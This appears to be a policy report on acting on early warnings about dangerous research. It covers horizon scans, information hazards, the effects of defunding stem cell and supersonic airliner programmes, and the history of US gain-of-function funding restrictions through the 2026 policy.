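The first response to an alarm should be cheap, quick and easy to reverse. A funder can commission a closer assessment, ask the researchers what safeguards they have, or postpone new grants for a few months. It can also pay for defensive work that would be useful even if the alarm proved false. Long bans and permanent loss of funding should wait for stronger evidence. The case for acting sooner is strongest when the next step cannot be undone. One of the 2020 topics was the use of gene drives in farming. Gene drives spread an engineered trait through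 a wild population, and Kemp and colleagues note the concern that somebody might release one with no way to recall it. Postponing such a release could be reasonable at a 7 per cent chance of serious harm.

### From warning to action

The World Health Organization (WHO) has applied the method to dual-use research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a 2021 scan prepared for WHO by Luke Kemp, who was also first author on the 2020 bioengineering scan. An international group looked two decades ahead and chose 15 priorities. One was the lack of a global framework for governing dual-use research, on which the experts disagreed sharply, with individual scores from about 1 to 99 out of 100. Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny* quotes the scan's prediction that the "influx of funding" for COVID-19 research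 could lead to better countermeasures but also to "the discovery of more virulent strains". A second WHO scan, *Emerging trends and technologies* (Kemp, Ilchmann and colleagues, 2022), lists 15 advances that might significantly affect global health.

WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* lists three developments since the 2021 scan: a global guidance framework, a pilot of it in Uganda, and an advisory group on dual-use research that met four times between April 2024 and January 2025. There is now also an online course, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. But WHO was already writing the framework when the scan appeared, so the scan deserves limited credit for it. The framework is also only guidance. WHO says its purpose is to help countries and others manage these risks, and it does not require any laboratory to stop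 work.

Scans have had clearer effects when the recipient controlled a budget and wanted advice on how to spend it. Wintle and colleagues report that a scan of Antarctic science led to roadmaps that guided investment by national research programmes. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, which helped to pay for the conservation scans, has used them in its planning. In both cases the scan mainly gave a funder new things to support. Acting on a scan that identifies a dangerous line of research means somebody has to give something up, and there is much less evidence that such scans work.

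Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, compares ignored foresight to Cassandra, the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody heeded. Ahern also thinks it is a mistake to expect every warning to lead immediately to new rules. Often the sensible first response is to provide money and expertise for studying the problem, since many warnings are false alarms. A measured first response can be hard to distinguish from no response, so it helps if the recipient has agreed in advance to reply by a certain date.

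Official early warning for legislatures has an uneven history. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) dates formal technology assessment to about 50 years earlier, when the United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment to examine the likely effects of new technologies. European parliaments copied the idea, and early examples included a Dutch body set up in 1986. Congress stopped funding its own office in 1995.

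Institutions can also shape the warnings they receive. In *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker analysed all eight foresight documents that WHO's research department published between 2021 and 2024. Tucker argues that WHO controlled the process and framed the findings to support its existing policies, while the experts' names gave them authority. If Tucker is right, the link between warning and action is weak partly because what an institution already intends to do influences what its scan finds.

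### The hazard of publishing the list

A list of dangerous possibilities may help people who want to cause harm. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that could do damage by spreading. A scan creates one even if every fact in it is already public, because it singles out the possibilities most likely to be dangerous. Checking the list more carefully makes it more useful to every reader, including attackers. In the worked example, an attacker who picks one of the 500 candidates at random has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a dangerous one. Picking from the first list raises the chance to 7 per cent, and picking from the list after a second review raises it to 39 per cent.

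The published scans limit the problem by staying general. The 2020 bioengineering list includes the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, which governments might use to make a population more subservient. It also notes that protein engineering could produce more lethal agents, but gives no method for either. This caution conflicts with good scanning practice. Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific topics are the most successful, and a funder can do little with a general warning about the misuse of proteins.

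One objection is that a general list gives attackers very little, because they have usually lacked skill rather than ideas. This has been a fair point, but AI may change that. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter warning of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. The letter called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. If AI supplies more of the skill, publishing a well-chosen idea becomes more dangerous.

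Secrecy also has drawbacks. A closed panel cannot canvass 700 people, outsiders cannot check its record, and those who could build a defence may never hear of the threat. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general topic and give the details only to people who can act on them. The 2026 conservation scan published a topic on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), a danger scientists had already warned about openly. It also dropped one submission that "raised ethical concerns", without describing them.

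Journals face the same choice whenever they receive a paper with dangerous uses. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors, which reviewed author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. Participants had trouble with differing definitions of dual-use research and with AI. A scanning panel could borrow these procedures and, unlike a journal, can agree on them before anyone submits a topic.

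### Watching AI, and using it to watch

Official scans were slow to cover the most general forms of AI. Tucker found that none of the eight WHO documents mentioned general-purpose AI or superintelligence. The 2021 dual-use scan mentioned a specific use of AI only once. This looks like a failure of early warning, although Tucker does not regard it as a failure, because the focus on particular medical uses kept attention on practical problems such as biased data. The conservationists, with their tiny budget, had listed artificial superintelligence in 2016, though their interest was in how it might help or harm the environment.

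Governments have since begun to watch AI more deliberately. In July 2026 the United States published a policy that ends federal funding for certain dangerous pathogen research. Nextgov reports that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy will also convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including research done entirely on computers. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous research.

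This is a mild first response, the kind the base-rate example favours, and it keeps a large and mostly harmless field open. However, designs can spread before anyone makes anything. The White House's AI Action Plan had already warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens, so the group is starting after at least two warnings. The group's usefulness will depend on whether the agencies decide beforehand which findings would justify restricting computational work as well.

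The European Union's AI Act has a more definite link between warning and action. Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. It does not have to act, but the alert, unlike a journal article, goes to a specific body with the legal authority to do so.

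AI can also do some of the scanning. The Publications Office of the EU's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI-assisted analysis extracted more than 8,000 research gaps from 87 sources, and a panel of experts reduced them to 127 questions. The same approach could be used to search for risky technologies, although this exercise looked only for gaps in knowledge. While preparing the 2026 workshop for the conservation scan, the organisers discovered that two submitted topics had been prepared with generative AI. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15.

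Gathering more candidates makes the false-alarm problem worse unless reviewers also get better at judging them. Suppose that AI expands the pool from 500 candidates to 8,000, and the number of dangerous ones rises from 5 to 10. With the same error rates, reviewers would catch 8 of the dangerous ones, twice as many as in the smaller scan, but they would also raise 799 false alarms. Only 1 per cent of flagged technologies would be dangerous. To get back to the smaller scan's 7 per cent, reviewers would have to cut the rate at which they flag harmless candidates from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

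## Withdrawing public funding

A government persuaded by a warning can usually stop paying for the research much sooner than it could outlaw the work. Defunding requires no inspectors and creates no criminal offences, and the next budget can reverse it. But it affects researchers only to the extent that they depend on that government's money. The main threat to its effectiveness is displacement, the movement of restricted work to other funders, countries or private laboratories.

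### Ways of withdrawing money

Legislators can withdraw funding through a rider, a condition added to a spending law. The best-known one in science is the Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996, which bars the use of the law's funds to create human embryos for research, or for research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more than a set level of risk (Kearl, *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*). A rider expires with its spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

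A funding agency can act alone by setting an eligibility rule, which determines what kinds of project may receive grants. In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced that it would stop supporting work that uses human fetal tissue. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports that the Pentagon issued a similar rule in October for tissue from elective abortions. An agency can also suspend grants while it decides what to do, as the United States did in 2014 for some experiments on dangerous pathogens. A government that is paying for one large project can cancel it.

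Conditions on public money can also affect work that the government does not fund. A funder may require a university to keep privately funded experiments in a separate laboratory, which makes them more expensive. A rider on a spending bill can block private work by restricting a regulator's budget. Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* describes a provision that stops the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review trials in which researchers make a heritable genetic change to an embryo. A company cannot lawfully run such a trial without that review, even with private funding.

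### How much a cut slows the work

Withdrawing all public funding from a field reduces total effort by a fraction *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is the public share of that effort and *r* is the fraction of the withdrawn effort that other funders replace. If the government pays for 60 per cent of the work and others replace half of that, effort falls by 30 per cent, and work that would have taken ten years takes about fourteen.

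| Fraction replaced (*r*), with *s* = 0.6 | Effort remaining | Time needed for ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 70% | 14 years |
| 0.9 | 94% | 10.6 years |
| 1.2 | 112% | 8.9 years |

The last row is possible because a cut can provoke other funders into spending more than the government withdrew.

Replacement money also takes time to arrive. If nobody fills the gap for three years and then others fill it completely, the field loses 1.8 years of work and the ten-year job takes 11.8 years. The delay then stops growing. The worldwide delay is smaller still. If a country does a third of the world's research and foreign laboratories carry on as before, a 30 per cent fall at home is a 10 per cent fall worldwide, and ten years of work takes about eleven.

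### The limits on embryonic stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but the method of obtaining them destroyed an embryo. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment ruled out federal support, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

According to *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), a government lawyer concluded in 1999 that the rider did not cover research on the cells themselves, since they are not embryos. NIH invited grant applications in 2000, but the incoming Bush administration put the applications on hold. In August 2001 it announced that federal money could support research on stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep renewing themselves) only if the lines already existed. Sandberg puts the number at 61. Most had been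 in contact with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

The 2001 rule increased federal spending on these cells, from nothing to about $24 million in 2005, but scientists lost the broader support they had expected and the use of newer, better lines. The case is therefore mainly a test of restricting what researchers could work on, and only partly of withdrawing their funding.

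The rule did not restrict private, state or local funding, but a laboratory using both federal money and newer stem cell lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically and organisationally separate. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who would have had to raise private money and equip a second laboratory: "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field."

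Other funders contributed, but slowly. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the rule. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, which had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to make research grants. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) puts state funding at $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what NIH spent on the field the following year. Furman and colleagues are more cautious because only a limited part of the money states had approved by then had reached researchers. Even so, *r* was clearly low at first and may have passed 1 by the end of the decade.

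President Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009. Two days later he signed a spending law that again contained Dickey-Wicker, and BNA Medical Research Law & Policy Report's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research* questioned whether the government could legally fund the research. NIH went ahead under the older interpretation of the rider. It has since approved 503 lines for use in research it funds (NIH, 2026) but still does not pay anyone to derive new ones.

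### What happened to American stem cell research

A simple count of papers before and after 2001 would be misleading, because the field was growing everywhere and American science was losing share in many subjects. Furman and colleagues therefore compared the field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both had an American breakthrough in 1998, and scientists considered them about equally important. No funding rule affected RNA interference, and few laboratories could switch between the two fields.

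They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often later papers from the United States and from elsewhere cited them each year. Leaving out adjustments for the age of each paper and similar factors, the estimate is a ratio of ratios:

effect = (change in US citations relative to foreign ones, stem cells) ÷ (the same change, RNA interference)

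A value of 1 means the policy had no effect, and 0.6 means American work fell 40 per cent short of what the comparison predicts.

The shortfall was about 51 per cent in 2001 and 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003. It shrank to an average of 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and in 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Over the seven years, the total shortfall was a little under three years of expected American output. If Americans were doing about a third of the world's work, the world lost at most about one year of output, and less if foreign laboratories did more as a result.

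The recovery was uneven. The top 25 American research universities fell behind by about a third on average but had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. Other institutions fell behind by 46 per cent and never quite caught up. Papers written with foreign scientists dipped only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell the most. State money came too late to start the rebound, so Furman and colleagues credit private donors and foreign partners with starting it.

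The rule was announced in August 2001, so it can have affected few papers published that year. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that uncertainty may have deterred scientists more than the rule itself did. The results look much the same with ordinary papers from the same journals as the comparison group, but with other stem cell research as the comparison group, the American shortfall appears only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust that last comparison because scientists could easily move from embryonic to other stem cells, which would have changed both groups.

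Vakili and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. Americans contributed to 34 per cent of them, the same as their share in RNA interference and more than their 29 per cent in other stem cell research. This finding conflicts less than it appears to with that of Furman and colleagues, because both studies describe an early lag followed by recovery. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's breakthrough, so the total for the whole period barely reflects the years when Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall.

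The overall count also hides a sharp fall in the work the policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, separated research that derived new cell lines from research that used existing ones. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005. Over the same period, the American share rose from 25 to 32 per cent in research on how stem cells turn into other cell types, and from 25 to 33 per cent in medical applications. There were only 94 derivation papers in eleven years, but the pattern fits the rule closely.

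### Where the work went

China and Britain each gained almost 17 percentage points of the world's derivation papers as the American share fell, and South Korea gained 8. Within the United States, output rose in states that funded the research early and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30 per cent of American papers. American stem cell scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the two comparison fields.

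Some of the foreign growth would have happened anyway. But Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said they saw the field as a strategic opportunity because countries like the United States were holding back. A government that defunds a promising line of research shows its rivals where they will face less competition. If they respond by expanding, *r* rises in places where the first government has no influence.

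Whether the stem cell policy failed depends on its purpose. A government that objects to paying for the destruction of embryos achieves its aim by not paying, even if others do. But if the aim is to delay a dangerous technology, withholding funds helps only if it slows development. The stem cell policy caused a delay of a few years at home and probably much less than a year worldwide.

### The supersonic airliner

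Public money is far more decisive than the arithmetic above implies when a project has large fixed costs. A biology laboratory with 70 per cent of its budget can still do most of its experiments, but an airliner programme with 70 per cent of its budget cannot produce a working aircraft.

President Kennedy launched the programme to build an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, days after Pan American took options on six of the rival British and French Concordes. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) describes how the government first asked manufacturers to pay a quarter of the programme's cost, which it conservatively estimated at $1 billion. They resisted because development would have cost more than the relevant parts of their companies were worth, with no profit expected for 15 years. By the end of 1966, when the prototype contracts were ready, the public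 share had risen to 90 per cent.

The commercial case had been weak from the start. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the programme, notes that the research institute whose market estimates Kennedy used had found "no economic justification" for it. Kennedy's proposal had called for an aircraft of 350,000 pounds, but Boeing's eventual design weighed 750,000, and its expected sonic boom was well above the proposal's limits. By 1971 the estimated price of each aircraft had risen from $10–15 million to $60–80 million. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969 and continued the programme although both were unfavourable.

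Congress ended funding in 1971, by 51 votes to 46 in the Senate according to Gizmodo, after the government had spent about $1 billion. Estimates at the time put the cost of finishing a prototype at $200 million to $1 billion more. Bugos reports that supporters sought private finance to continue that year, but airlines, manufacturers and investors showed too little interest. Boeing officials had privately worried that a failure could bankrupt the company, according to the encyclopedia entry *Supersonic Transport*. With *s* at 0.9 and *r* at zero, the formula leaves a tenth of the effort, but development stopped entirely because a tenth of the money was not enough to build an aeroplane.

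The American decision to withdraw funding did not prevent supersonic airliners from being built. It also did not push their development to Europe, since Britain and France had already committed to Concorde in 1962. Both governments kept funding the aircraft, and it entered service in 1976. However, airlines flew only 14 production aircraft, the programme never recovered its development costs, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers commercially since 2003, according to MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707*.

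The United States tried again in the 1990s. NASA spent an estimated $1.6 billion on research to help Boeing build a supersonic airliner, but Boeing decided against it, and NASA dropped the programme in 1999. Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Boeing Abandon Supersonic Jetliner Project* (1999) reported that the blueprints would be archived. Public money was necessary for such an aircraft but not sufficient. This makes the 1971 cancellation a weaker example of defunding, because Congress withdrew support from something that few others wanted enough to buy. In 1973, regulators also banned commercial sonic booms over American land, which removed much of the market. One case cannot show how much of the long absence of supersonic airliners was due to the lost funding, the boom rule or the economics.

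### Slower, elsewhere or out of sight

Defunding is most likely to slow a field when even the smallest useful project is expensive and nobody else expects to profit from the result. Neither was true of stem cell research. A university could equip a laboratory with one large donation, patients and companies wanted treatments, and several governments were eager to lead. Under those conditions, the work moves to other funders and countries after a delay about as long as it takes to raise money and build laboratories. For stem cell research, the delay was roughly three years for the richest universities and longer for everyone else.

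A cut can also increase danger while reducing effort, because public grants come with safety and ethics conditions that private money may lack. If public grants fund 60 per cent of the work and others replace half of what is withdrawn, total effort falls from 100 to 70, but the part outside those conditions rises from 40 to 70. If a unit of unsupervised work is *m* times as likely to cause an accident as a unit of supervised work, the yearly risk of an accident rises when *m* is greater than 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of withdrawn work that others replace. When they replace half, the risk rises only if private research is more than twice as dangerous. When they replace nine-tenths, it need only be about 11 per cent more dangerous. If private laboratories eventually finish the whole project anyway, the total accident risk rises if their work is at all more dangerous.

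This calculation assumes that private work escapes all the public conditions, which is too pessimistic where general laws apply or universities hold everyone to the same rules. It also covers only accidents during the research, not harm from the results. But the stem cell case suggests that withdrawing funding does reduce oversight. All 503 lines that NIH has approved came from work outside its own grants, because NIH does not fund derivation. Laboratories still submitted them for ethical review, because approval made the lines eligible for use in federally funded research. Before 2009, lines created after the cut-off date could not qualify, so laboratories did not have this reason to submit them. Moon and Cho also report another researcher's argument that American output lagged partly because scientists had moved into companies, where they have less incentive to publish. If so, some of the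 apparent American decline was research moving out of public view, whether or not the 2001 rule caused the scientists to leave.

### Careers and neighbouring research

A government can restore funding to a field faster than the field can replace the scientists who left. In dual-use research, those scientists may have the skills needed for defence.

The best recent evidence on how defunding affects researchers comes from the broad American science cuts of 2025, which were not aimed at dangerous research. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* surveyed about 1,900 holders of NIH grants for developing research careers. Compared with a year earlier, 52 per cent felt somewhat less likely to continue doing research and 18 per cent much less likely. Together these groups made up 1,329 people, but only 343 respondents had suffered a significant disruption to their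 own funding. The cuts therefore seem to have discouraged many researchers who did not lose money, perhaps because of government restrictions on research topics, which 63 per cent of those explaining their answer cited. In a smaller pilot survey, *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*, 60 per cent were considering work abroad. Both surveys measured intentions, and many people who think about leaving will stay. A narrow cut with a clear explanation would probably frighten fewer researchers.

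Restrictions also affect related research, sometimes for the better. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* judged that the 2001 rule had probably helped work on non-embryonic stem cells, because more federal money went to it. That would be a good outcome for differential technology development if the related work can replace the restricted research. Fetal tissue is a harder case. NIH spending on projects using it had already fallen from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in 2024, before the ban, but HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* points out that manufacturers use cells derived from it to make vaccines, including those for rabies and hepatitis A. NIH says that newer methods can take over, but research in any area where they cannot would suffer.

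A substitute may have done more than the funding rule to shift research away from embryonic stem cells. Scientists can now reprogramme adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones. NIH's support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly level since 2019, while its support for research on reprogrammed cells has kept growing. NIH last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023, and in January 2026 it paused the approval of new lines to review whether researchers still need them. Most of the shift towards reprogrammed cells happened when federal money was available for both kinds of cell.

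## Restricting dangerous pathogen research in the United States, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, dangerous pathogen research in the United States has gone through a voluntary pause, a suspension of federal funding, several versions of case-by-case review and a second suspension. In July 2026, the government banned federal funding for part of the field.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of it is harmless, but experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity are disputed. Scientists who do these experiments hope to learn which natural strains are most threatening and how to prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that an altered pathogen will escape from a laboratory, or that somebody will use the published results to make a weapon.

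### The bird flu pause

In late 2011 two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one at the University of Wisconsin, announced that they had used H5N1 bird flu to make viruses that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They did not resume until January 2013, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

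The government wrote its first rules in March 2012. The policy required agencies to review research likely to make certain agents more lethal or more transmissible (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Reviewers could ask for a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

The researchers ended their pause except at laboratories in the United States or with American funding, which were to wait until the government set its conditions. The government did so in February. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, report that the conditions applied to H5N1 and 14 other agents, and that some advocates of tougher oversight were unhappy with them. The voluntary pause had given officials a year to prepare, but it did little to reduce the disagreement between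 the two sides.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It asked researchers who already had federal money for such work to pause it voluntarily. Tests on natural strains could usually continue, and agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

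Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had let 10 of them go ahead, five on influenza and five on MERS. One argument for exempting the MERS work was that researchers needed laboratory animals that could catch the disease in order to test treatments. The pause had at first stopped a good deal of work that officials, after reviewing it, wanted to continue. Exemptions were a fairly easy way to correct this, though the other 11 projects did not receive them.

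NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would now go through an extra review before the final funding decision. Reviewers had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework applied only to enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly virulent and capable of spreading uncontrollably, and it excluded routine surveillance and vaccine production. Only a handful of projects reached the reviewers in its first years.

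### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 policy to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan, where researchers had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The policy required special review for more studies than before, though for fewer than officials had first proposed. It divided the research into two categories and required department-level review for the more dangerous one, which involved pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

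In a New York Times article that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised, supporters of the policy called it the clearest set of rules in the world for such work. They also wanted Congress to extend it to all research, regardless of who funded it, and wanted rules on using artificial intelligence to design microbes.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, though they took nearly 15 months.

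NIH carried out the order in June 2025. According to its notice, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended all other projects that met the definition, at least until the new policy was in force, and told grant-holders to review their ongoing research. It suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal Science.

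| Period | Measure | Research covered | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Voluntary pause | Spread of H5N1 between mammals | Researchers stopped for a year |
| From 2012 | Review of dual-use research | 15 agents and toxins | Agencies could demand safeguards or end funding |
| 2014–2017 | Funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS | 21 projects halted, 10 later exempted |
| From 2017 | Department-level review | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A handful of projects reviewed |
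| 2024 | Combined review policy | A wider range of agents, in two categories | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the research met a definition | 40 projects suspended |
| 2026 | Ban on federal funding | Any biological agent, if the research meets a definition | Suspended projects stayed suspended |

The rules first covered one virus and now cover every pathogen. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the latest step as a move from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. The new approach can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but it is less clear than a list, so scientists and officials may disagree about which research it includes.

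### How the 2026 policy works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- It makes a biological agent more harmful.
- It disrupts helpful immune responses to the agent or weakens a vaccine against it.
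- It makes the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect.
- It makes the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
- It changes which species or tissues the agent can infect.
- It makes a human, animal or plant population more susceptible.
- It creates or restores an eradicated or extinct agent.

Making mirror organisms falls under the first outcome. The last outcome would rule out reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which a team led by an NIH scientist did in 2012, according to 虎嗅网.

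The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an outbreak that hospitalizes more people than the health system can treat, and trade losses in an important farm product. Harm from spreading dangerous information can also count.

The first condition excludes little, because a "biological agent" can be any microorganism capable of harming a living thing, and ordinary studies of drug resistance may produce one of the seven outcomes. Most exclusions therefore depend on the second condition, which is a matter of judgement. A footnote says reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

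Research that potentially meets both conditions falls into a middle group. It can receive federal money only after outside reviewers confirm that it does not meet the full definition. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy sets no figure for that likelihood, but it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

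Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences funding must declare in writing whether the proposed work falls into either group, and the institution must certify the declaration. If the work might qualify, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the scientist applies. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment or adds safeguards to keep it from becoming dangerous.

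These papers then go to a single independent review body for the whole government. It should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an expedited review. Agencies can request an expedited review for declared emergencies and matters critical to national security. The funding agency makes the final decision. A scientist whose project later appears to meet the full definition must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

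The review body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative declarations each year, chosen at random, with no minimum. If scientists made 20,000 such declarations in a year, auditing 25 per cent would mean 5,000 audits, or about 20 every working day. A single body would struggle to do that on top of its ordinary reviews, so the real share will probably be much lower.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to both institutions and individuals, whether they lied or failed to recognise an unexpected danger. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false declaration could lead to a fraud claim.

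Parts of the policy are inconsistent or unclear. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and another gives them 180. The policy also requires a risk mitigation plan before potentially dangerous research can receive funding, yet defines such a plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" that research. This probably means that the plan should remove the danger rather than just contain it, but a cautious university lawyer could read the definition as a ban on the research.

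### Research outside the ban

The ban does not cover purely computational work or most privately funded research. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would require legislation, and leaves the question to a working group. A university or company that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report dangerous or potentially dangerous private projects to its main funding agency every year. The policy strongly encourages it to stop these projects but does not require it to. The policy only asks institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing may affect their chances of getting such money later.

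The supporters of the 2024 policy had identified the same two gaps. One expert quoted by Zimmer and Mueller (2024) thought that restricting private work through the institution would be effective because NIH funds research almost everywhere. This argument is persuasive for universities but much less so for a company that has never sought a grant. Zimmer and Mueller also note that wealthy cryptocurrency investors have funded pandemic prevention research, so donors might replace some of the lost federal funding.

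### Putting the policy into practice

When the White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, NIH kept the flagged projects on hold through a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. In early September, the projects were still paused, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed no implementation requirements.

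The government was due to set up the review body by 26 October. Agency guidance was due on 17 or 25 November, depending on whether the 120 days run from the date on the policy or from its release. It is unclear whether the agencies had met either deadline by early December. Institutions have until January 2027 to appoint their committees.

NIH has also proposed new safety rules for all laboratory research with biohazards. NIH (2026) opened the draft for comment from August to October. The rules would cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version. They could do more than the funding ban to keep private projects under supervision, because they would set safety conditions for research that the ban does not restrict.

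### How likely a pandemic from a laboratory is

The case for all these restrictions depends on the probability that the research will start a pandemic, which nobody has been able to estimate precisely. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, made the best-known estimate with Thomas Inglesby in 2014. They estimated from the records of American laboratories handling dangerous agents that about 0.2 per cent of laboratories had an infected worker in any given year. In simulations, one such infection with an easily transmissible influenza virus had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic in a given year.

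If ten laboratories worked for ten years at those rates, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1 and 10 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so each year of work in one laboratory would kill, on average, between 200 people and 1.4 million. If the low figure is right, research that prevented even one in a thousand deaths from seasonal influenza would easily be worthwhile, but it is hard to imagine any experiment that would justify the risk if the high figure is right.

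Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam work, replied that these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions, which included vaccinating staff and isolating anyone exposed. He calculated that such research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. On that estimate, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, the average toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year, which would be too low to justify restricting the research because of the risk of accidents.

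The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier's figure is implausibly low because it depends on each precaution working almost independently of the others. A badly run laboratory may neglect several at once, and a worker who hides an exposure prevents both isolation and early treatment. Fouchier was right, however, that an average across laboratories may exaggerate the danger at a very careful one. The risk assessment that NIH commissioned during the 2014 pause gave no absolute accident rate because data on human error in laboratories were too poor. It compared altered viruses with natural ones instead.

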